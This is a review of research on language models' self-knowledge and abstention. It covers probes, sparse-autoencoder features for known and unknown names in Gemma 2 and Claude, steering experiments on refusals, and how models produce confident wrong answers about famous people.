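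Linear probes on the hidden states mostly exceeded 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. By then the model may have written that information is missing, which gives these probes an advantage over probes applied only to the question. A classifier applied to the reasoning text might do equally well.

When the probe indicated that a problem was unsolvable, the researchers inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop rather than guess. Abstention by the weakest model rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point. The probe's timing was useful, but much of the increase came from the inserted text, since abstention reached only 26.1% when the researchers made the model stop early without the warning.

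Training models to reason may make the problem worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, found that reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, and that performance fell in mathematics and science too.

### Questions nobody can answer and questions one model can't answer

An undefined symbol makes a problem unsolvable for everyone. As with SelfAware's unanswerable questions, a model can detect the defect by reading carefully, even if it cannot tell which facts it has learned.

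Wagner's results show how separate recognising an unanswerable question is from recognising one's own ignorance. On SelfAware, the answerability signal in Llama 3.1 8B differed by 1.67 standardised units between unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that Llama got wrong. It differed by only 0.12 between the answerable questions Llama got right and those it got wrong, so it barely separates trivia that Llama knows from trivia it doesn't. When Llama fails to act on this signal, it is failing to use information about the question, which is hardly evidence about whether it uses knowledge of its own ignorance. In GPT-4o and Gemma 3, a different signal, confidence in an answer, did predict abstention.

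*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark of over 3,500 questions built around this distinction. A model must answer each question, reply that the question is defective, or reply that it is beyond the model's abilities. The last reply is correct when the question has an answer that the model fails to give. These are some of the results on factual questions, with no search tools allowed.

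| Model | Answered correctly | F1 for defective questions | F1 for its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4% | 69.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2 | 67.4 |

The models recognised defective questions about equally well but differed widely in recognising their own limits. When they lacked a fact, they often treated the question as defective. For example, the question of which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008 has a definite answer, but models called it vague or unverifiable.

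On mathematics, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored an F1 of 84.8 at recognizing its own limits, while the version trained to reason scored 0.0, although both solved about 80% of the solvable problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training teaches a model to expect a solution, so it attributes its failures to missing information.

A high score for recognizing its own limits is still weak evidence that a model has self-knowledge. The answerable questions of fact mostly need several steps of research, while the unanswerable ones come from SelfAware. A model could label every research question "beyond my abilities" and every philosophical question "defective" and get a perfect F1 in both columns. The score doesn't penalize a model for declining a question it could have answered, because declining counts as failing to answer. Only the accuracy column would show that a model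 was sorting questions by type, and accuracy is low for all these models anyway.

Ren and colleagues also trained two small models on mathematics problems, giving −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for admitting that a solvable problem was too hard. This reverses the incentive in Abstain-R1, where a wild guess scored better than an honest admission. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, F1 for recognising its own limits rose from 35.6 to 54.1 on factual questions, which the training had not included. But the training problems labelled as too hard had been rewritten by the researchers to be extremely difficult, so the model may have learned to recognise questions that look hard.

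### Humility copied from classical Chinese

Some unused signals do depend on what a model has learned. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose training text researchers can search, and compared real names with similar invented ones that almost never occur in that text. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.90. The models still preferred specific completions for both, such as a named birthplace, even when a vaguer phrase would have been true. The signal reflects familiarity with a name, and nobody had trained these models to decline.

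The classical Chinese model goes one step further, because it does produce phrases of ignorance. The researchers behind *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* trained it from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of histories, poems, religious works and other old texts, and gave it no later training in conversation. They measured its uncertainty by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

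Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of the text's *n* tokens. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

The researchers wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented events, and 92 mixed prompts that attached an invented action to a real event. In one mixed prompt, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed prompts. Some of this difference may come from odd wording, since "the art of flying" would be surprising in any examination record.

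The researchers measured expressed uncertainty at seven points during training by sampling 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and searching them for phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". On average, the phrases appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. Self-knowledge would make them more common for unfamiliar questions.

One explanation is that officials in the training texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed, confident answer. The model reproduces the formula when a question resembles exchanges in its training texts, but it has no such pattern to follow for unfamiliar questions. This is the closest thing to refusal mimicry that anyone has directly observed, because the researchers know the whole training text and can identify the convention the model copied. Outsiders can't trace a commercial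 chat assistant's refusals to their source in this way.

The evidence is still thin. The keyword search also counts passages in which a character in a story doesn't know something. The seven measurements come from one training run and are not independent, so the researchers call the difference suggestive. The copied formula introduces an answer, whereas a refusal is given instead of one. The model is unusual and small, with 318 million parameters, about one twenty-fifth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

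Models in other languages showed neither the reversal nor a link between uncertainty and its expression. GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019 with 1.56 billion parameters, had 2.5 times as much perplexity on invented history as on real history. It expressed uncertainty in 2.7% of continuations for familiar questions and 4.7% for unfamiliar ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given "The population of Mars is approximately", it continued with 6.6 billion people.

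## Features in Gemma 2 and Claude that respond to known and unknown names

Chat models are trained to decline some questions, unlike Pythia, GPT-2 and the classical Chinese model, so a signal of unfamiliarity inside a chat model could trigger a refusal. In two chat models, researchers have found features that respond to whether the model recognises a name, and have changed the model's refusals by changing those features. Ferrando and colleagues worked mainly on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and a team at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

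### Scoring features by how often they fire

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database. They gave the base model, which is Gemma 2 before any chat training, sentences to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Unlike SelfAware's labels, these depend on what the model itself can recall. The labels are rough because a model can guess some facts, such as a city's country from the sound of its name.

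The researchers then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. They scored every feature by the difference between two firing rates:

*s* = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature that fires on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.6. To find features for known names, the researchers instead subtracted the rate for unknown names from the rate for known ones.

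A high score on films alone could come from something peculiar to obscure films, such as foreign titles. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and picked the top one. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. This left one known-name feature, in layer 13 of 26, and one unknown-name feature, in layer 15.

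The known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The misspelling of Jordan is visible in the text, but recognizing "20 Angry Men" as wrong requires having learned the real title, which suggests that the unknown-name feature depends on what the model has learned.

These are chosen examples, so a test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended is more informative.

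| Model | Known-name feature fires | Unknown-name feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The unknown-name feature fired more often in all three models, but in the two Gemma models it failed to fire on almost half of the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

The features might also respond to how predictable the words are, since a model that has learned the film's title gives "Men" a high probability after "12 Angry". Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature's activity had no correlation with the probability of the token it fired on, which counts against this explanation. The known-name feature's correlation was 0.067. Ferrando and colleagues call such correlations negligible, but a feature that fires on 0.6% of tokens can't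 correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. The correlation would be about 0.067 if the tokens it fires on were almost a full standard deviation more predictable than average.

### Adding the features and removing them

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted the replies that contained stock phrases admitting ignorance. The unmodified model declined to answer some of the questions. The researchers then steered it with one feature at a time, from the last token of the name up to the start of the reply.

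Steering with the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature lowered refusals slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but the steered model made up an answer. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength to check whether any steering of that strength would make the model decline.

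They then removed the unknown-name direction by replacing every weight matrix *W* that writes to the hidden state with *W* − *W***d**ᵀ**d**, where **d** is the feature's direction as a unit row vector. This stopped every component from writing along **d**, and refusals fell sharply.

Removing a direction is better evidence about ordinary refusals than steering with it, because removal takes away something the model would otherwise have computed. But the random features were a control only for the steering, so it is unclear how much removing some other direction would reduce refusals. The removal also affects every layer and every word, so the model may have been using that direction for something other than names.

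Ferrando and colleagues also found how the features might affect recall. In Gemma 2, early layers gather the name at its last token, and attention heads (separate units within an attention component) in later layers copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. For the player Kawhi Leonard, two such heads extract words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend less to unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name even for known names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. At about a quarter of the steering strength used for refusals, the reduction was reliably larger than with random features in nine out of ten comparisons. The unknown-name feature can therefore influence whether the model retrieves a fact, so it probably doesn't represent the result of that retrieval.

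The effects were weaker in larger models. Gemma 2 9B showed similar but smaller changes in refusal. Its best unknown-name feature reduced attention more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best did so in nine. Llama 3.1 8B already declined many questions about unknown names, so the researchers also tested it on questions about known names. Adding Llama's unknown-name feature raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the known-name feature did not make the model answer more.

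### A signal older than the refusals

The sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 learned their features from the base model, which had no refusal training. Yet those features also affected whether the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues infer that refusal training connected "I don't know" to a signal already in the base model.

If they are right, training a model to imitate refusals can teach it to refuse based on what it does not know. When the training examples pair refusals with names the model has rarely seen, its internal signal for unfamiliar names predicts those refusals well, so it may learn to rely on that signal. It could then correctly refuse questions about names that look nothing like those in the training examples. Pythia has a signal for rare names that researchers can read but the model does not use, which is what one would expect before such training.

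A later result seems to conflict with the earlier findings. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 2B's hidden states separate invented from real names perfectly, but that a direction for detecting invented names was nearly perpendicular to a direction for refusing. The cosine between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, was 0.12 both before and after chat training, so the training had not brought them closer together.

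This is weak evidence against a connection. Later layers can turn activity along one direction into activity along another, so perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Galeone and colleagues built both directions from the output weights for words such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", so the cosine may have stayed the same only because chat training changed those weights little.

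### Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation behind Claude's refusal to answer a question about Michael Batkin. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, with 30 million features, and used it to graph which features raise or lower others on a given prompt. They then tested the graph by changing the features in Claude itself.

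When Claude continues text outside the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". It declines only when it responds as an assistant.

1. Features that respond to any exchange between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Refusing is therefore the default.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These also seem to come on for any name unless something suppresses them.
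3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
4. A separate path from the word "sport" promotes the names of sports, and one of them becomes the reply once the "can't answer" group is weak enough.

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

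With this arrangement, a model can decline questions about names it has never seen, because failing to recognize a name is enough to trigger a refusal. The Bielik models, by contrast, answer by default and almost never decline.

The arrangement also produces a characteristic error. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were active, though less strongly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features substantially, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Claude eventually refused. Claude declined without intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

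In this pair of questions, Claude answered only the one about the famous name. This doesn't show that Claude lacked the fact in both cases, because it may know a real Karpathy paper and have named the wrong one. A stricter test would use several questions about Karpathy, including some that Claude can reliably answer, and measure whether the "known answer" features change with the question. If they don't, the label "known answer" overstates what they represent.

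Lindsey and colleagues report that strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, although the graph suggests that it might. They usually had to change features by much more than the features' ordinary activity to get interesting effects, and they take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published those successes.

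Factors other than name recognition also affect these features. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking Claude to play a child increases the activity of an "I don't know" feature even though Claude knows the answer. A feature for hard problems also affects the model's "unknown answer" response. Difficulty can be a cue in the question itself, so some of Claude's refusals may depend on how hard a question looks as well as on whether Claude recognises the name.

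### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Ferrando and colleagues wrote that their result "shows that models can have self-knowledge". Another version of the abstract uses "suggests that models might". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the features they found don't indicate which facts the model has about a name.

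The method used to find these features does not separate knowing a name from knowing a particular fact about it. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the request, so the hidden state at "Men" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the director or the running time. The labels don't separate the two either. The researchers tested six kinds of fact about films and counted a film as known if the model got two right, even if it got the other four wrong. Their refusal test used only names for which the model had got every fact wrong, so it left out questions about unknown facts for known names, which could have separated the two kinds of knowledge.

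Predicting errors about famous names is much harder than recognising the names. Brzezinka tried to separate the Bielik models' right and wrong answers about famous athletes. The best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but the results varied with the model and the marking scheme. One probe did worse than probes fitted to shuffled labels.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, and found a feature at the end of the question that predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature fires on statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature may carry information about the particular fact, but names labelled unknown contribute almost only wrong answers, so familiarity with the name could account for part of the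 score. The researchers left out every question that the model refused, so the result doesn't show whether the feature affects refusals.

### Very large pushes and ordinary values

To produce refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. If the vector is at right angles to the state, the sum is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the original state and points 63 degrees away from it. Replies can be erratic at such strengths. In one of their examples, the unsteered model was asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born and answered Berlin. With steering, it declined at strengths of 200 to 400. At 500, which is within the range they used, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of an unrelated word.

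Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the two features matter at the values they take on ordinary questions. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. Counting stock phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues did, put abstention at 92% for the same steered replies. They then set the unknown-name feature to a chosen value at the last token of the name in 400 more questions.

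| Value of the unknown-name feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Left alone (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering produces | 49.0% |

A high but ordinary value added 1.5 points, which could be chance. The extreme value added 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering. The published method also steers the tokens after the name, including the last one, where the model generates the first word of its reply. Much of its effect probably comes from those tokens, and steering them can make the model decline without affecting how it recognises the name.

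Raising the feature on unknown names is not an ideal test, because it is often already active there. Che and Li therefore paired questions about known names with questions of the same kind about unknown names and swapped the feature's values between them. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. If the feature accounted for the whole difference, giving a known name the value from an unknown one would raise abstention by 28 points, and the reverse swap would lower it by the same amount.

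They did the same for a broader direction, the average hidden state for unknown names minus the average for known ones, in both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, where the difference in abstention was 45 points. The table gives the share of the difference that each swap reproduced or removed.

| What Che and Li swapped | Unknown value put into known question | Known value put into unknown question |
|---|---|---|
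| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, broader direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, broader direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the single features is distinguishable from zero. With only 148 pairs in Gemma, the test could easily miss a modest effect, since 20% of the difference is a change in eight answers. But it would have detected an effect large enough to explain most of the refusals. The same kind of edit can also work at ordinary values. When Che and Li applied it to a direction for obeying an instruction to refuse, refusals rose by 29 points.

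The broader directions still partly support the idea that unfamiliarity causes refusals. In Llama, giving a known name an unknown name's usual value along the direction made the model abstain almost as often as it does on unknown names. The reverse swap had very little effect, so Llama must have other routes to a refusal or hold the same information in several places. In Gemma, the reverse swap removed 61% of the difference between known and unknown names, so its refusals depend on something along that direction. Unfamiliarity therefore affects refusals in both models, but the two published features account for little of that effect.

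This does not overturn what Ferrando and colleagues found when they removed the unknown-name direction from Gemma's weights, because Che and Li changed only one token at one layer. Removing the direction concerned with obeying instructions to refuse lowered refusals by 6 points when done at a single token and by 45 points when done at every layer and token. An edit at one token may similarly understate how much the model relies on the unknown-name feature.

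Che and Li also tested whether the known-name feature helps the model recall facts, using 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma answered correctly 11 points more often when the question used the common name than the rare one. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain. The known-name feature is more active for the common name, but copying only that feature recovered none of the gain, so its activity isn't what lets the model find the fact.

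Single features have also failed to control refusals in other tests. Galeone and colleagues multiplied the activity of a different unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B by up to 50, and refusals did not change. That feature was in layer 22, so it had few later layers to influence. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse.

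Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, which had a much stronger effect than removing 200 random ones. This comparison alone doesn't show that the features control refusal, because the model made more things up after the removal. On names labelled known, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers, which were only 8% even before the removal, fell to zero.

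## Wrong answers recalled about well-known subjects

Refusing based on whether a name is familiar does little to prevent false answers about famous people, such as Claude's false claim about Andrej Karpathy's paper. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how such answers arise and whether a model can learn to refuse instead.

The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in the text that models train on. A model that has learned this link may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct. (Obama actually taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so "taught" would have made a better example.) The model may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. If the same process produces both answers, a signal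 that registers only the process can't be used to distinguish the true answer from the false one. A model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston, however, has nothing to recall when asked where she was born, and may just produce a plausible city, such as Portland.

### Blocking attention from the subject

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed the sentences, and the researchers sorted the completions.

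1. They marked each completion right or wrong.
2. They ran the same sentence again while blocking attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later positions could not copy information about the person.
3. They measured how far the model's probabilities for its output had moved.
4. They took the average movement for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer that moved further is an associated error, because it relied heavily on the person's name. Any other wrong answer is an unassociated error.

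The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the original distribution, *Q* the one after blocking, and *M* the average of the two, it is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If blocking changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.53. If it changes them from 50% and 50% to 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.007.

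LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six relied on the subject. Mistral's proportions were similar.

LLaMA's hidden states and output probabilities were similar for associated errors and correct answers. The hidden states at the person's name had nearly the same average length in both groups, but were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. By layer 25 of 32, the states at the end of the sentence had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Little information about the person had reached the states for unassociated errors, so they still mostly reflected the sentences' shared wording. LLaMA also concentrated its output probability on a few tokens for correct answers and associated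 errors, but spread it over many for unassociated errors.

Part of this resemblance arises because the sorting selects associated errors for their reliance on attention to the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements. They point out that corrupting the hidden states at the name also strongly affects both associated errors and correct answers, and they treat this as independent evidence. It isn't very independent, because information about the person can reach the end of the sentence only through attention, so corrupting the hidden states at the name removes much of what blocking attention removes.

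### Page views do almost as well as a probe

The researchers next tested whether common methods for detecting false answers work on both kinds of error. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 new examples of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Score | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
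|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the sentence | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last-token probe on Mistral gave the same pattern, with 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones.

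The page-view score is the most revealing because it uses nothing from the model. It measures only how often people read about a person on Wikipedia, yet it separates LLaMA's correct answers from its unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe closes only about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Much of the probe's apparent self-knowledge could therefore be sensitivity to fame. A person's fame, like the familiarity of a name, doesn't show whether LLaMA knows who that person's mother was.

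A subject's fame doesn't help distinguish associated errors from correct answers, because both become more common as fame increases. Between the people with the fewest page views and those with the most, the share of questions LLaMA answered correctly rose from 5% to 52%. Associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of answers, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%.

An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this failure. Of the errors LLaMA naturally makes, 84% are unassociated, so page views alone would score about 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48 = 0.81.

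The type of fact may also help the probes, as the question's topic did on ParaRel. A stricter comparison would therefore fit and test the probes separately for each type of fact.

How often a film or song is mentioned together with the model's answer predicts errors better than the popularity of the film or song. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer. This count alone separated right answers from wrong ones with about 88% accuracy for films and 87% for songs, compared with 70% and 68% for popularity. For birthplaces, its accuracy was only 62%, because a player and a city rarely appear together.

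Wrong answers still tended to have the kind of link that Cheang and colleagues describe. When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more famous than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, and appeared alongside the subject more often than the correct one did in 20% to 40%. It might name a film's producer instead of its director. The more often a wrong answer appeared alongside the film or song, the more probability the model usually gave it. This relationship was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, so a moderately larger model would not necessarily fix the problem. These are correlations with Wikipedia counts, and Ni and colleagues do not claim that frequent association causes the overconfidence.

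### Training LLaMA to refuse each kind of error

Detecting information with a probe doesn't show what a model can learn to do with it. Cheang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned LLaMA in two separate runs. Each run's training data contained 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged, and 1,000 errors, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals. One run used unassociated errors and the other used associated errors. They then tested both versions on 200 new questions of each kind.

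After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

The 28% and 29.5% correspond to 56 and 59 questions out of 200, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the training made LLaMA refuse somewhat more questions about people it had recalled something about, but it refused about as often when the recalled answer was right as when it was wrong. The AUROC of its refusals is 0.76 for separating correct answers from unassociated errors and 0.49 for separating them from associated errors.

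The training would still be useful across all 12,293 questions if the refusal rates from the test held for the whole set and LLaMA gave the answer it gave before training whenever it did not refuse.

| Original completion | Number | Refused after training | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29.5% | 2,472 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 28% | 1,012 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 82% | 1,329 |

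LLaMA would lose almost a third of its correct answers, but the share of its answers that are correct would rise from 29% to 51%. Associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining errors, compared with 16% before the training. A user would see fewer false statements, but a larger share of them would be about well-known people, where a false answer is likely to sound plausible.

R-Tuning, which trains a model on all of its errors together, would face the same difficulty on these questions. Five in six of the examples that teach the model to express doubt would be unassociated errors, so the model could do well in training by expressing doubt whenever it recalls little about the subject.

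Cheang and colleagues argue that training on associated errors worked poorly because the hidden states for these errors are too varied to share a feature that the model could learn to refuse on. That fits the 33%, but the 23.5% for unassociated errors may have a simpler cause. In this run, the questions LLaMA had to refuse and the ones it had to answer were both mostly about people it had learned about. Unfamiliarity therefore didn't help it tell them apart, and training gave it no reason to refuse when it recalled nothing.

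The fine-tuning was also light, adjusting a small set of added weights in a single pass over 2,000 examples. A longer run with more data might pick up a weak signal that this one missed. Some signal was available, since a probe fitted directly on associated errors could flag 43% of them but only 23% of correct answers.

### Does the model represent recall or truth?

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness" in their hidden states and encode only patterns of recall. The published version claims that internal states *mainly* reflect recall, which is easier to defend because the probe's AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. Page views do not help detect associated errors, so the probe must be picking up something other than fame.

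What the detection test picks up depends partly on the threshold used to sort the errors. Cheang and colleagues set it at the average reliance on the subject among correct answers because they assume that a correct answer relies on the subject. But some correct answers, perhaps about half, must fall below that average, while every associated error lies above it. The test therefore compares wrong answers that all relied heavily on the subject's name with correct answers that relied on it to varying degrees.

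This could bias the results in either direction. A probe could score above 0.5 without any information about truth by detecting how strongly an answer relies on the name, since the answers that rely on it more strongly are more likely to be wrong. Correct answers that rely weakly on the name probably have lower probabilities, so including them would lower the AUROC of answer probability towards the reported 0.49. Comparing associated errors only with correct answers above the same threshold would remove both problems.

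The probe may also understate what LLaMA represents. It read the last layer, where the hidden state is mostly used to predict the next token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, often got the best results from middle and later layers. The low separation in Cheang and colleagues' clustering measurements is also weak evidence, because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can contain a direction that helps distinguish true from false answers even if the two groups overlap in most other directions.

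Orgad and colleagues' own results partly agree with those of Cheang and colleagues. Orgad's team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, a probe achieved an AUROC of 0.89 at recognising questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 at recognising questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A stable mistake is hard to identify from the model's internal activations, as one would expect if the model produces it in much the same way as a correct answer.

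Errors are easier to predict once the model has written its answer. In the chat version of the same Llama model, Orgad and colleagues predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.77 at the end of the question and 0.83 at the words of the answer. In Mistral, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.85. They also used a Mistral probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including some that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right.

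In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and computed how often each score ranked the correct answer higher. A linear probe on the hidden states beat every score based on output probabilities for all three models and all four types of fact they tested, including spouses, which Cheang and colleagues also used. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

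One of their questions closely resembles the Obama example. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the model apparently associated the name with the engine instead of the bus. The probe nevertheless ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the BMW answers. This case is not conclusive, because a preference for answers that repeat a word from the question would produce the same ranking. But the results over all the questions are hard to explain if hidden states contain no information about truth.

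*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly assumes that the model has the right fact but a competing association determines its answer. It reports that such errors are easiest to expose by altering keywords in the question. This method did less well than hidden states and uncertainty scores on school maths problems, so it isn't a general test of truth.

These findings are more compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues than they seem, because judging a proposed answer is a different task from predicting, before answering, whether the answer will be right. An assessment that forms after the answer, like Gemma 3's stated confidence, can't cause a refusal unless the model drafts an answer first. LLaMA and Mistral couldn't draft answers because they were completing short sentences, so the experiments don't show how associated errors behave in larger chat models that reason before answering.

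### Knowing whether anything is being recalled

Even if LLaMA represents only recall, that is arguably a limited form of self-knowledge, because recall depends on what the model has learned and bears on whether it should answer.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, give this reply some support in 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to classify answers as true or false, then blocked attention from the important words of the question. This changed the probe's output for some answers but not others. The answers for which it changed were more often correct and tended to concern more famous subjects. A second probe predicted which group an answer belonged to from the unaltered hidden states, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models for which the paper gives its main results. The hidden states therefore contain readable information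 about whether the question is contributing to the judgement of an answer.

Luo and colleagues describe this as self-awareness, but the second probe shows only that researchers can read the information. Refusal training is better evidence that a model can act on similar information. After training on 2,000 examples, LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors and only 29.5% of correct answers, although the people in the test were new and the sentences had the same forms in both groups. A model that relied only on the wording of the questions would have had trouble doing this, unless the four types of fact differed greatly in difficulty.

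LLaMA still did not learn to detect whether it has a particular fact. It may have learned to refuse when a person is obscure, or when little information about the person reaches the end of the sentence, two conditions that usually occur together. Either rule would make it treat questions about a famous person's father and spouse the same way, even if it had only one of those facts.

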